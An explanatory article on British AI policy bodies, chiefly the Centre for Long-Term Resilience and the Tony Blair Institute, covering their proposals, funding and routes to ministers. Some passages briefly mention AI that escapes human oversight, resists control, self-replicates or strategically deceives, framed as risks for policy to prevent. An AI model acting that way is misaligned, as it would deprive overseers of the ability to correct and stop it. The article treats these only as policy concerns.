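# British AI policy research organisations: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Tony Blair Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other think tanks

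## Who advises the British government on AI, and how does advice reach ministers?

British AI policy research organisations are bodies outside government departments that study artificial intelligence and advise ministers, officials and Parliament on it. Most are think tanks, which do research to change policy. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) works on disasters that AI and biotechnology could cause. The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), which the former prime minister founded in 2016, argues that the state should build and use AI. The Alan Turing Institute is the national institute for data science and AI, and ministers have pushed it towards defence. Other organisations include think tanks close to the political parties and institutes with no party ties.

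Their papers often use the term "frontier AI", which means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry, unlike a model that only reads X-rays. Because the most capable models keep improving, a model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 would not count in 2026.

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train and run AI models. The electricity matters as much as the chips. OpenAI pulled out of a planned British data-centre campus in 2026, citing regulation and high energy costs, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*.

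State capacity means the staff, skills, data, money and equipment a government needs to act. A law that requires safety tests on frontier models achieves little if no official knows how to run them. Much of Britain's capacity for this is in the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, which grew out of the 2023 Frontier AI Taskforce. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of AISI's American equivalent at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's, which implies about $80 million for AISI.

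### Four kinds of organisation

CLTR is an independent think tank with its office in Whitehall, among the main government departments. It works on what it calls extreme risks, which are high-impact threats with global reach, such as an engineered pandemic or a major AI accident. CLTR says it was founded because immediate issues constantly draw policymakers away from long-term ones, and it offers government "extra hands" to make up for this. It describes its advice as impartial and non-partisan, though it wants the state to do more about extreme risks and chooses its subjects accordingly.

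The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) publishes policy papers as a think tank does, and also advises governments for a fee. It is far larger than any other organisation in the field. Its *Financial Statements and Reports for the Year Ending 31 December 2024* (2025) give an average of 786 employees, 122 active projects, a presence in more than 40 countries and a turnover of $161.3 million. These figures cover its work worldwide, so they overstate how many people work on British policy. Blair is its unpaid executive chairman. He is also its only subscribing member, which is roughly like being the sole shareholder in a company that pays no dividends.

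The Turing is mainly a publicly funded research institute, though it also advises government. Its policy work on security comes from its Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS). Its core public money comes through the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder. This funding gives ministers leverage over the Turing that they do not have over CLTR or TBI, because they can put its grant in question if they dislike its direction.

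The remaining think tanks treat AI as one subject among many. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR) is close to Labour, and Policy Exchange is close to the Conservatives. The Institute for Government (IfG) studies how well government works. Its *Governance and funding* describes it as a non-partisan charity with about 50 staff in Westminster, a more typical size for a British think tank than TBI's.

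### How advice travels

Published reports are the most visible route and the easiest to ignore. A think tank releases a paper, briefs journalists and hopes that an official copies a recommendation into a document for the minister. Timing matters a great deal. When the government broke up its technology department in July 2026, Dunlop's *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* set out the IfG's case that the change was a mistake, but acknowledged that it was already done.

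Select committees, which are cross-party groups of MPs or peers who examine a department or a subject, offer a more formal route for advice. A committee publishes a call for evidence, think tanks send written answers, and the committee may then question some of their staff in public. It can adopt a think tank's proposal as a recommendation in its report. By convention the government replies to the report in writing, though it need not agree. The Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons committees, questions the prime minister in person.

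Private briefings leave much less of a public record. Departments publish registers of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, but each department decides which meetings count. Corderoy and Geoghegan (2026), in *Government deletes record of Tony Blair meeting after Democracy for Sale questions*, investigated an entry for a June 2025 meeting between Blair and Shabana Mahmood, then justice secretary. The register listed the meeting as official business for "stakeholder engagement". When the two journalists asked under the Freedom of Information Act what the pair had discussed, the Ministry of Justice said it held no records and that the meeting was "party-political". The entry disappeared from the register several days after the journalists asked the government for comment.

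Nothing in that account links the meeting to AI, but it does show a problem peculiar to TBI. Blair is both a former Labour leader and the head of an institute that sells advice to governments, so a department can classify a conversation with him as either party business or government business, and it has to publish a record only if it is government business.

In a secondment, an organisation lends a member of staff to a government department for some months. The researcher takes instructions from civil servants, sees drafts that outsiders never see, and returns knowing what officials will accept. Departments and public bodies also commission research, paying an institute to answer a question of their choosing. They get work they can use, but the institute gives up some say over what it studies. The Tony Blair Institute's projects for governments go further than a commissioned report, since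 its staff work alongside political leaders to carry out policy.

Advice also reaches ministers through people who move between jobs in research organisations and government. Jade Leung, for example, helped to set up AISI, became its chief technology officer and also served as the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would leave both full-time posts at the end of September 2026, become AISI's vice-chair, and take a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. Such moves probably influence policy more than any report does, but their influence is the hardest to measure, because a finished policy does not show which ideas its drafters brought from former employers.

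Outside organisations also compete with advice from inside the state. On 30 November 2026 AISI published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). The Associated Press reported that Burnham told the Liaison Committee the same day that AISI thought, but was not certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. No think tank has such a direct channel to the prime minister, but think tanks can propose laws or criticise ministers in public, which officials cannot easily do.

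### What charity law allows

Many British think tanks are charities, and charity law limits their politics less than people often assume. The law distinguishes between a charity's purposes and its activities. Under the Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities*, which covers England and Wales, a charity cannot have a political purpose, which the regulator defines as furthering the interests of a party, or securing or opposing a change in law or policy. This is because a charity must benefit the public, and for constitutional reasons neither the Commission nor the courts can rule on whether a change in the law would do so.

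A charity may, however, engage in political activity, such as pressing for a new law, if this supports its charitable purpose. It may even spend all its resources on this for a period, but lobbying must not become its sole and continuing activity. In the Commission's example, it would refuse to register a group that existed to oppose a new airport runway, but would accept an environmental group that opposed the runway as part of wider work.

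The same reasoning applies to AI. In 2024 Labour promised a law on frontier AI, usually called the AI bill. A body that existed to advance research and public education on AI safety could be a charity and campaign for the bill, but a body whose only purpose was to get the bill through Parliament could not be a charity.

Charities face stricter rules when they deal with political parties. A charity may back a specific policy that a party also backs, but it must not give support or money to a party, a candidate or a politician. The Charity Commission's *Political activity and campaigning by charities* allows charities to meet MPs, discuss policy at party conferences and have an MP speak at a project launch. It also tells them to seek to engage equally with all the major parties, and warns that a charity that deals with only one may put its neutrality in doubt. IPPR and Policy Exchange are registered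 charities, so each may share a party's outlook and supply it with ideas, but neither may campaign for its election. In February 2026, the Commission's *Charities and campaigning reflections ahead of the Senedd and local elections* repeated that the regulator would stand by charities' right to campaign.

These limits attach to charitable status. "Not-for-profit", the description that TBI uses of itself, does not bring them on its own.

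### Who in government receives the advice

For three years, most advice on AI went to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created DSIT in 2023 to bring science, digital policy and AI together, with the aim of making Britain a "science and technology superpower" by 2030. Keir Starmer's Labour government enlarged the department after taking office in July 2024. According to Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, Labour moved the Government Digital Service into DSIT from the Cabinet Office, along with the Incubator for AI, which builds AI tools for the public sector. Kanishka Narayan became the junior minister for AI and online safety in September 2025, under the technology secretary, Liz Kendall.

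Burnham replaced Starmer on 20 July 2026, after a Labour leadership election. He removed Kendall, dissolved DSIT, and made Narayan the first British AI minister to attend Cabinet. Attendance is a step below full membership, and Narayan has no department of his own: his post straddles the Cabinet Office and the enlarged business department. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, and the IfG's account of the split give this division of DSIT's work:

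| Work that DSIT did | Where it went in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector, AISI | Cabinet Office and the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
| Government Digital Service, with the Incubator for AI | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
| Online safety and telecoms | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
| Science and innovation | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |

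The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce followed on 24 July. It directs the government's whole AI strategy and leads on AI in public services, whereas the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023 researched the risks of frontier models. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) names the Vaccines Taskforce of the Covid-19 pandemic as a model because it was clearly accountable to the prime minister.

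The lines of command are less clear than that comparison suggests. Narayan leads the Taskforce, which reports to him and to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo. Its chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to Burnham. Vallance was the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023 and then Labour's science minister. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported in August that a civil servant, Ollie Ilott, heads the unit beneath them as director general. The announced remit includes growth, prosperity and better public services, which is closer to TBI's concerns than to CLTR's, although AISI moved into the same office.

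Ministers defended the break-up by arguing that technology underpins every industry and public service, and so belongs inside the departments that deal with them. Critics thought it wasted time. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* quotes Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, who called it "a big mistake", and reports a warning from AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, that civil servants leave when reorganisations seem random. Dunlop estimates that such changes could cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity.

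Her more specific objection is that Narayan has to bring AI into public services, yet neither of his two departments hosts the Government Digital Service, whose engineers would do much of the work. This is a real gap. She also argues that a move to the centre of government will not necessarily speed up the adoption of AI, because the Digital Service had difficulties when it sat in the Cabinet Office. That is a single precedent about digital services in general, so it is a reason to doubt the new arrangement but does not show that it will fail.

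The reform moved AI policy closer to the prime minister but dispersed related subjects across departments. In the clearest example, it separated AI security from the cyber brief for the first time, according to The Record, a cyber security news service. A think tank with a proposal on AI-enabled cyber attacks now has to persuade both the Cabinet Office and the culture department, which took over cyber policy.

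## What does the Centre for Long-Term Resilience mean by resilience to extreme risks?

CLTR has been concerned with risks that fall between government departments since its early work. If a laboratory accidentally released an engineered virus, the health, defence and science ministers would all have to respond, but none has much reason to spend money on the problem beforehand. CLTR recommends building resilience, meaning the ability to anticipate, prevent, withstand and recover from a shock.

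*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), the report that set out CLTR's early programme, covers two kinds of extreme risk. Global catastrophic risks could cause great loss of life across the world, and many researchers set the threshold at roughly 10% of humanity. Existential risks could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's potential. Britain could recover from a terrible pandemic but not from human extinction, so only anticipation and prevention help against existential risks.

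### Origins and ideas

CLTR's website does not name its founders. By June 2021 Angus Mercer was chief executive and Sophie Dannreuther was director. Mercer had been a policy adviser in the international development secretary's office and Dannreuther a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office. Both were affiliates of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Their co-author, Toby Ord, worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had written *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk.

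CLTR had other ties to the two universities. Cassidy Nelson, who contributed to the biosecurity chapter, worked at the Oxford institute and sat on CLTR's board. Jade Leung, later AISI's chief technology officer, was also on the board and helped with the AI chapter while she worked at OpenAI. Jess Whittlestone, who also contributed to the AI chapter, was then at the Cambridge centre. She has a doctorate in behavioural science, had worked on AI risk and policy since 2018, and was CLTR's head of AI policy by August 2023. This small network gave a new think tank expertise it could not have built alone, but it also makes agreement between CLTR, Oxford and Cambridge weaker evidence than agreement between three unconnected bodies.

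CLTR says it took its subject from academic research on existential risk and its model for organising government from private-sector risk management. It also credits "some of the ideas" of effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited money and time. By this, CLTR chiefly means choosing problems that are important, neglected and tractable. It also lists social justice, meaning concern for the victims of events such as Covid-19.

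Ord's risk estimates show why AI and biology came first. *Three lines of defence*, his written evidence to a House of Lords committee in January 2021, put the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years at about 1 in 6. It put the risk at 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human aims, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 from all natural risks together. He called these rough personal estimates and said other experts would differ. The Future of Humanity Institute's announcement of *Future Proof* did not include those caveats, and quoted Ord comparing the odds to Russian roulette.

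### The proposals in *Future Proof*

*Future Proof* focuses on AI and biosecurity because policymakers give them less attention than climate change and nuclear security, an argument that does not depend on those odds. Ord and colleagues leave climate change and nuclear security aside, though they accept that these are probably the best-known extreme risks. This applies effective altruism's test of neglect to British government policy. The report rates the government's attention to each subject by colour: green where policy is extensive, amber where it is limited, and red where there is almost none.

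AI received an amber rating. The government had set up an Office for AI, an advisory AI Council and a centre for data ethics, but it spent very little on foreseeing the full range of risks. The AI chapter divides the risks into misuse, such as fake videos made to disrupt politics; accidents, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road; and structural risks, where widespread use of AI causes mass unemployment or concentrates power in a few companies and states. Human-level AI that did not share human values would itself be an extreme risk.

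| Subject | Rating | Main proposals with a price |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Amber/red | One body responsible for all biological threats (£1 million a year); a council and liaison officer to link bioscience and security (£1 million a year); a prize for new diagnostics (£3 million, once) |
| AI | Amber | Tracking of AI progress (£600,000 a year); a scheme to bring technical experts into government (£1.5 million a year); stress tests of computer and AI systems throughout their lives (£200,000 a year) |
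| Risk management | Amber | A central risk function (£8.3 million a year); a safety authority for defence software (£5 million a year); a red team, which looks for weaknesses by playing the adversary (£800,000 a year) |
| Research | Green/amber | Free compute for AI safety research and socially beneficial uses (about £35 million a year) |

CLTR hoped to get a large effect from a small sum with the £3 million diagnostics prize, which would go to the first group to turn raw metagenomic sequencing data into results a clinic could use. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the DNA in a patient's sample and compares it with known pathogens, at an estimated £100 a sample. In early 2020 it would have shown doctors a new virus whose closest relative was SARS.

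Other proposals have no price because they change a rule. One would keep AI out of Britain's nuclear command and control systems, since automation there makes an accidental launch more likely without a matching benefit. Another would require companies that make custom DNA to screen orders for dangerous pathogens. Ord's evidence to the Lords puts the cost of screening at zero, which is true for the Treasury but not for the companies.

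The annual figures add up to about £53 million, but this total is rough and probably counts some money twice. The £8.3 million for risk management almost certainly comes from Ord's earlier evidence, where £8.26 million covered both the new bodies and a £4.14 million fund for their first projects. Those projects included tracking AI progress, recruiting AI experts and running a red team, all of which *Future Proof* also prices separately. The estimate for the defence software authority also rose from £538,000 in January to £5 million in June.

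CLTR also wanted to change how the Treasury values future costs and benefits. When officials compare policies, they discount these by 3.5% a year, so £1 billion of damage in 30 years' time counts as about £356 million today. Ord and colleagues wanted a lower rate that falls faster over long periods and gives no weight to mere impatience. They added that the formula is unsuitable for major disasters, because it assumes that future people will be richer and so need the money less, whereas a disaster could leave them poorer.

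### Who owns a risk, who challenges the owner and who checks both

The central risk function was the most ambitious of the costed proposals on risk management. It responded to the National Security Risk Assessment, a restricted document in which officials construct a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk and score its likelihood and impact. The National Risk Register is the public counterpart.

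The method could miss rare, very large events in several ways. Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer (2022), in *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy*, a joint paper by CLTR and its university allies, objected to the assessment's two-year horizon. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 40% chance of happening within 50 years but only about a 2% chance within two, so a two-year assessment makes it look minor compared with floods.

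Ord's evidence to the Lords adds that the assessment left out low-probability and emerging risks and relied too heavily on recent events. Officials added volcanic ash to the assessment only in 2012, after eruptions in Iceland in 2010 and 2011, although records from the 1700s had shown the danger. They also described risks partly by what they thought it "reasonable" to plan for, so they could overlook a disaster too large for any existing plan.

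Covid-19 is CLTR's main example, though a slightly awkward one. The 2017 register listed emerging infectious diseases as possibly causing up to 100 deaths, a gross underestimate. Yet *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), from the House of Lords committee to which Ord gave evidence, notes that the government had ranked a pandemic among its highest-priority risks for a decade. Officials planned for influenza, however, and made no plan for a lockdown. A more accurate register would not have been enough, because someone also needed to check whether the plans were adequate.

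CLTR borrowed its remedy, the "three lines of defence", from business. Government departments are the first line because they own the risks. Each relevant department would have a unit of two to six civil servants for extreme risks. In Ord's version, the business department would have a three-person AI unit costing about £260,000 a year. The unit's work would include following AI progress and bringing in technical experts, while the minister would remain accountable for the risk.

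An Office of Risk Management, led by a government chief risk officer, would assign each risk to a minister, judge whether the responsible department's plan was adequate and press for changes. Ord had first wanted a deputy national security adviser in this role, with a staff of ten. The joint paper, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk also published, compares the chief risk officer to a conductor, who does not have to play the solos. Expertise in viruses or AI would stay with the departments and outside specialists.

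A National Extreme Risks Institute outside government would audit the departments and the central office. *Future Proof* proposes making it accountable to Parliament and funding it with an endowment, so that ministers could not cut its budget when money was short. Its staff would have security clearance so that they could read and test the government's plans. Ord and colleagues considered giving the job to the National Audit Office, which already audits public spending, but thought it would lack expertise in extreme risks.

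The Lords committee largely agreed with the diagnosis. It found a bias against unlikely, high-impact risks and also called for a chief risk officer. Its view carries weight because it had heard 85 witnesses and read a restricted version of the assessment. But it had some ties to CLTR's circle. One member, Lord Rees, had co-founded the Cambridge centre, and he and another member, Lord Browne, had endorsed *Future Proof*.

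A company's chief risk officer reports to the chief executive but can also go to the chair of a board committee, who is usually independent. Ord copied this arrangement with an oversight committee. It is weaker in government, because a company's board can dismiss its chief executive but a committee of experts cannot dismiss a minister. An official who tells a minister that a plan is inadequate therefore depends on the prime minister's support, as Ord recognised when he asked for someone with political backing and "clout". But prime ministers are as prone as anyone to put urgent matters first, which is the problem the new post was meant to correct.

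### Following a risk through an AI system's life

In 2023 CLTR applied the same preference for early action to AI alone. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani et al., 2023), a briefing by CLTR and CETaS, the Turing's security centre, argues that policy works best at the point where a risk first arises. The briefing, which Whittlestone co-wrote, divides an AI system's life into three stages.

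During design, training and testing, developers may use personal data without consent, consume a lot of energy or leave a model open to theft. The model may also acquire dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyber attacks, and nobody has a method that guarantees it will follow its designers' intentions. Once in use, the model can cause accidents, be used maliciously or make ordinary errors. The harm from an error depends on the setting. An algorithm that aims an advertisement badly is harmless, but a similar one that allocates social care could deny help to people who need it.

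Over the longer term, AI can do harm even when no system fails and nobody misuses one. It may displace workers, entrench discrimination or make reliable information harder to find. It may also push states into an arms race and concentrate wealth in the companies that own the best systems.

For every stage the briefing offers measures under three goals: to let government see what is happening, to spread good practice, and to reward or enforce it. There are 25 measures in all, of which these are typical:

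| Stage | Visibility | Good practice | Incentives and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, training and testing | Developers report compute use, training data and test results | Standards for safety tests | Registration of developers, perhaps followed by licensing |
| Deployment and use | Government collects reports of incidents | Checks before release and monitoring afterwards | Legal liability; bans on AI agents in some critical functions |
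| Longer-term spread | Statistics on jobs lost to AI | Coordinated labelling of AI-generated content | Public compute; redistribution of exceptional profits |

Suppose a developer trains a model that could help someone design a pathogen. At the first stage, government needs to know that the capability exists, so the developer reports its test results and an outside auditor repeats the tests. Both use a standard that defines what result would be too dangerous. Officials learn who is training such models through registration, and a regulator could stop the release if Parliament had created a licence for them.

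If the developer releases the model anyway, the task becomes harder. Monitoring may catch a suspicious user, incident reports may reveal a pattern, and the threat of liability gives the company a reason to look. None of this helps much if anyone can download the model, because the developer can't see how people use their own copies. By the last stage the knowledge may have spread through many systems. The briefing warns that automated "cloud laboratories", which carry out biological experiments on instruction, could make and test pathogens at scale.

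The example supports early action, but one of the best remaining barriers is a company refusing to synthesise the dangerous DNA, which is not a stage in the life cycle of an AI system. *Future Proof* had proposed this safeguard two years before the 2023 framework. A minister who relied on the framework alone could overlook it, so the framework works better as a checklist for AI policy than as a complete plan against any one disaster.

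The briefing also doesn't set out where ministers should begin. Janjeva and colleagues state that they do not try to measure or compare risks. That made it easier to discuss privacy and bioweapons in the same document, but a government with a fixed budget still has to choose which risks to address first.

### How well the insurance analogy works

CLTR often describes resilience as an insurance policy. *Future Proof* compares the modest cost of its proposals with the more than £300 billion that Covid-19 had cost Britain in 2020, a figure based on the rise in the forecast government deficit. On those numbers, cutting the yearly chance of such a loss by 1 in 5,000 would be worth £60 million a year, more than the cost of the whole programme, even if Ord's 1 in 6 estimate is too high.

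The calculation assumes that the spending works. Insurance pays out after a loss, whereas CLTR's programme is meant to limit the damage, and a risk office's plans may prove useless. Only part of the programme concerns pandemics, since most of the money would go on compute for research. Even good preparation would not have saved the full £300 billion.

A lack of past cases makes the programme hard to judge as well as to price. Insurers set premiums from thousands of earlier claims, but there are none for human extinction or for an AI that escapes control. A decade without a disaster would also be weak evidence that the programme works. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, ten years will pass without one about 90% of the time, even if nobody prepares.

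The Lords committee thought that the government's scores for likelihood and impact could mislead ministers and give them false confidence. The criticism applies at least as strongly to Ord's scores. The committee preferred general resilience, because a country that can cope with many shocks does not need to predict which one will come. *Future Proof* goes some way towards this by asking the risk office to rate vulnerability as well as likelihood. Officials can test whether hospitals would survive a long power cut without knowing what might cause it. This is the strongest part of CLTR's method, but it helps less with AI that resists human control, because nobody yet knows what withstanding it would involve.

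Another objection is that ministers who spend their limited time on catastrophes that may never happen may neglect the harm that AI already does, for instance to a benefit claimant whom an algorithm wrongly marks as a likely fraudster. Janjeva and colleagues write that AI developers have long preferred to forecast future risks rather than support policies that would help now, and they want government to consult people whom AI has already harmed. But they argue that ministers need not choose, because many of the same measures address both kinds of harm. For example, an audit before release can find racial bias as well as the ability to carry out cyber attacks.

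That reply is fair for audits and incident reports, but weaker where money, staff or parliamentary time is short. Asking which risks are neglected does not settle the matter either, because attention shifts. In 2021 *Future Proof* said that policymakers often discussed bias while largely ignoring the wider range of AI safety risks. By August 2023 the briefing described public attention drifting towards existential risk while present harms remained "largely unaddressed". CLTR has nevertheless kept its focus on severe risks, including in its later proposals for emergency powers and its work on loss of control, where AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop them.

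## Why does the Tony Blair Institute want the state to build and use AI?

TBI mainly fears that Britain will fail to use AI. Blair argued in September 2026 that countries that do not adopt a major new technology fall further and further behind, according to The National's *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair* (2026). CLTR, by contrast, wants the state to prepare for the harm AI might do. TBI accepts that AI is dangerous, but it thinks a government needs its own experts and experience with the technology before it can control AI or benefit from it.

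### A think tank inside a consultancy

TBI's revenue roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, the years when it turned to AI. Stacey (2023), in *Rise and rise of the Tony Blair Institute*, put TBI's 2021 revenue at over $81 million, up 78% in a year. UnHerd (2023) reported that some insiders saw TBI as a "McKinsey for world leaders".

TBI's advisory business gives its policy staff colleagues who have worked inside ministries and know what officials can deliver. It also means that a paper urging governments to reorganise themselves around AI advertises TBI's own services.

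TBI may soon have software to sell as well. Geoghegan, Bulman and Ramalho da Silva reported in *Blair bids to build own AI tools to rival Palantir* that TBI had set up an "AI Incubator" to develop tools that help political leaders make decisions. The tools would run on top of other companies' language models, and TBI hoped to sell them to governments, particularly in the Gulf. The journalists' sources linked the project to a restructuring in which dozens of staff lost their jobs. These claims come mostly from unnamed insiders, and TBI declined to comment, but a public job advert for an engineer confirms that the Incubator exists. The journalists also describe TBI as heavily reliant on money from Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle.

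### The 2023 report with William Hague

Blair wrote the *New National Purpose* papers with William Hague, a former Conservative leader, and they offered the ideas to every party. The first, in February 2023, called for a "strategic state" organised around science and technology. The second, on AI, followed on 13 June 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT.

Blair and Hague (2023) argued in *A New National Purpose* that Whitehall had misjudged AI for years. Its official advisers had overlooked transformers, the design behind modern language models, until ChatGPT made headlines. Most people who understood the newest systems worked for private companies, and Britain depended too much on one of these, the American-owned Google DeepMind. The government spent roughly £200–300 million a year on AI, just over 1% of its research budget.

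Blair and Hague gave two reasons for not leaving AI to the companies. Competition keeps companies from making safety their priority, and a company that controlled the most advanced systems could become more powerful than a state. They argued that regulation alone would not solve this, because officials can't regulate what they don't understand. The state therefore needed its own AI capability for safety as well as for growth. This argument puts the report closer to CLTR than TBI's later work is. Blair and Hague also adopted CLTR's idea that researchers who use more public compute should face more outside scrutiny, and they thanked CLTR's Jess Whittlestone.

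Their central proposal was a national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel. A company would give it the code and other details of a new model. Sentinel's scientists would test the model for dangerous behaviour, try to work out how it reached its answers, and develop ways to contain it. They would keep some tests secret so that developers could not train later models on them. Sentinel would send the results to a new British regulator, and within five years it would become the "brain" of an international regulator comparable to the body that inspects nuclear facilities.

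Companies would take part voluntarily at first. Later, international law might require the largest ones to join, or member governments might refuse to buy powerful models that had not gone through Sentinel's tests. The laboratory would also fund research into kinds of AI that people could understand and control more easily than language models. Its job would be to understand the most capable systems, without making them more capable unless safety also improved.

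Blair and Hague set four conditions without which they expected Sentinel to fail:

- enough money to work at the cutting edge
- freedom from normal Whitehall rules on hiring and spending
- a technical expert in charge, such as the head of a leading company's laboratory
- tight security, to keep dangerous models from leaking

The first condition was very expensive to meet. Their benchmark was DeepMind's budget before it merged with Google's own AI team, about £1 billion a year, which was three to five times the government's total spending on AI. They added that funding no laboratory would be better than funding one too small to matter globally.

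Blair and Hague wanted some of the money to come from the Turing, whose AI work they would wind down because it had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge" of the field. The Turing could keep its work on digital twins, which are computer models of physical objects and systems. To show that money was not the only problem, they pointed to Mila, a publicly funded institute in Montreal, and EleutherAI, an open-source research group, which had both done important work on fairly small budgets. But Mila's example weakens the case for giving Sentinel DeepMind's budget, unless testing the largest models costs far more than ordinary research. That is plausible, since the tests need a lot of compute, but Blair and Hague did not estimate the cost.

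The condition about leadership also has a weakness, because it could create a conflict of interest. A director from a leading AI company would know where to look for problems but would be judging former colleagues and perhaps a future employer. Blair and Hague saw this danger in a related proposal to bring company experts into government for a year at a time. They wanted a code of conduct to limit it, but a "not onerous" one.

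Blair and Hague also wanted the new AI taskforce to report directly to the prime minister, and the government's advisory AI Council to be closed. They asked for at least £2 billion a year for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which backs high-risk research, and for researchers to get ten times as many AI chips as ministers had planned. A new procurement agency would buy early-stage products and accept that many would fail. Companies would have to label deepfakes. A retraining fund, perhaps financed by a levy on the most automated industries, would help workers who lost their jobs to AI.

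They also wanted governments to discuss international bans on some AI capabilities, including self-replication and strategic deception. AI that acts on its own, instead of advising a person, might prove too dangerous to develop beyond a certain level.

### The argument for AI in public services

Public services were one part of the 2023 report, but they became TBI's main subject the following year. TBI makes its main case for the state building and using AI in *Governing in the Age of AI* (2024), which it wrote with Faculty, a British company that sells AI systems to public bodies, including the Welsh health service. The argument has three premises, and the savings depend on all of them.

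The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) starts from the claim that AI can do many of the tasks that make up a public-sector job. A housing officer, for instance, reads applications, checks them against the rules, writes letters, visits tenants and settles disputes. AI can plausibly help with the paperwork but hardly at all with the visits. TBI therefore counts the tasks AI could do rather than the whole jobs it could replace.

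AI also has to save time on those tasks. In support, the Tony Blair Institute cited a finding that knowledge workers who used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, completed 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster. This is real evidence about office work, but we can infer little from it about work in a prison or on a hospital ward. An officer who has to check every letter for mistakes will lose some of the time the AI saved.

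The last premise is that government can put the time saved to good use. If the housing officer saves an hour a day, she can see more tenants, or the council can employ fewer officers. If neither happens, the officer may be less harried, but the public gains nothing else. This is the weakest step in TBI's argument, and it depends more on managers and ministers than on technology.

### How TBI estimated the savings

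TBI quantified the argument in July 2024, days after Labour took office. *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024) covers nearly 6 million employees, whose pay cost £240 billion in 2022–23. The researchers took their list of tasks from O*NET, an American database that breaks about 900 occupations into 19,281 tasks. They had GPT-4 sort the tasks by features that make automation easier or harder and estimate how much time AI could save on each. They then calculated the time saving for each occupation and applied the results to British employment data.

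They found that AI could partly automate more than 40% of tasks and save a fifth of all working time. They then excluded the time saved by 2.3 million people in understaffed professions, such as nurses, doctors and some teachers, because they assumed AI would reduce these workers' unpaid overtime rather than their numbers. That left a sixth of working time, worth £41 billion a year in wages. Running the technology would cost about £4 billion a year, leaving a net saving of £37 billion.

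According to *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs* (Dunton, 2024), TBI estimated that the saving would reach £10 billion a year by the end of the first parliament and the full £34 billion by the end of the second, with about 1.15 million jobs lost over two decades. A government could instead spend the money on more front-line staff, and TBI calculated that 1% of GDP would pay for an NHS workforce about a third larger.

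If ministers chose to cut jobs, the loss of a sixth of the workforce would be concentrated in part of it, because TBI assumed no losses among the 2.3 million people in shortage professions. About a million posts would have to come from the other 3.7 million or so, more than one in four.

The use of GPT-4 drew immediate criticism, beginning with 404 Media's report *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research*. TBI's researchers had decided that basing the forecast on interviews with experts would be too difficult. Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, compared their method to writing down the answers from a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy. She argued that a language model's output would not be evidence however the question was worded.

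TBI replied that it "did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results", according to PC Gamer's *AI predicts that AI job automation is beneficial* (2024). Its researchers had written a set of rules for GPT-4 and refined them on about 200 tasks, comparing the answers with experts' assessments and published studies, before applying the rules to the whole database. TBI called this training, though it mostly described writing better instructions. It also defended language models as a form of "wisdom of the crowd", because they learn from a vast amount of human writing. TBI checked its estimates for management analysts and project managers against an experiment on similar work. The estimates, 24.7% and 19.5%, were close to the measured result.

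Bender's comparison goes too far, because a toy's answers would not have matched the experiment. But the check covers only two of 900 jobs, both office jobs of the kind that researchers have studied most. The 200 test tasks were about 1% of the total, and TBI had adjusted its rules until GPT-4 agreed with experts and published studies, which made some agreement inevitable. The result is a reasonable guess about desk work but a much weaker one about the work of a prison officer or a paramedic, and it is not precise enough to distinguish £37 billion from, say, £25 billion. Blair said at the launch that such figures could not be definitive.

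The American job descriptions are a separate problem, which better British data can partly solve. Nguyen (2025) describes a pilot survey by the Office for National Statistics in which 1,915 public-sector workers kept diaries of how they spent two days. Werner (2025) reports that the Turing and two government bodies used the survey to estimate that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, could support about 41% of public-sector working time. This estimate does not confirm TBI's 40%, because TBI counted tasks that AI could partly automate while the Turing counted hours in which AI could help, and neither figure measures time saved.

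### What happens if government recovers only some of the time

Even if GPT-4 judged every task correctly, the £37 billion saving depends on government turning all the time freed outside the shortage professions into lower pay costs. If government recovers only part of it, but still spends £4 billion on software and data because staff use the tools, the net saving is £41 billion multiplied by the share recovered, minus £4 billion.

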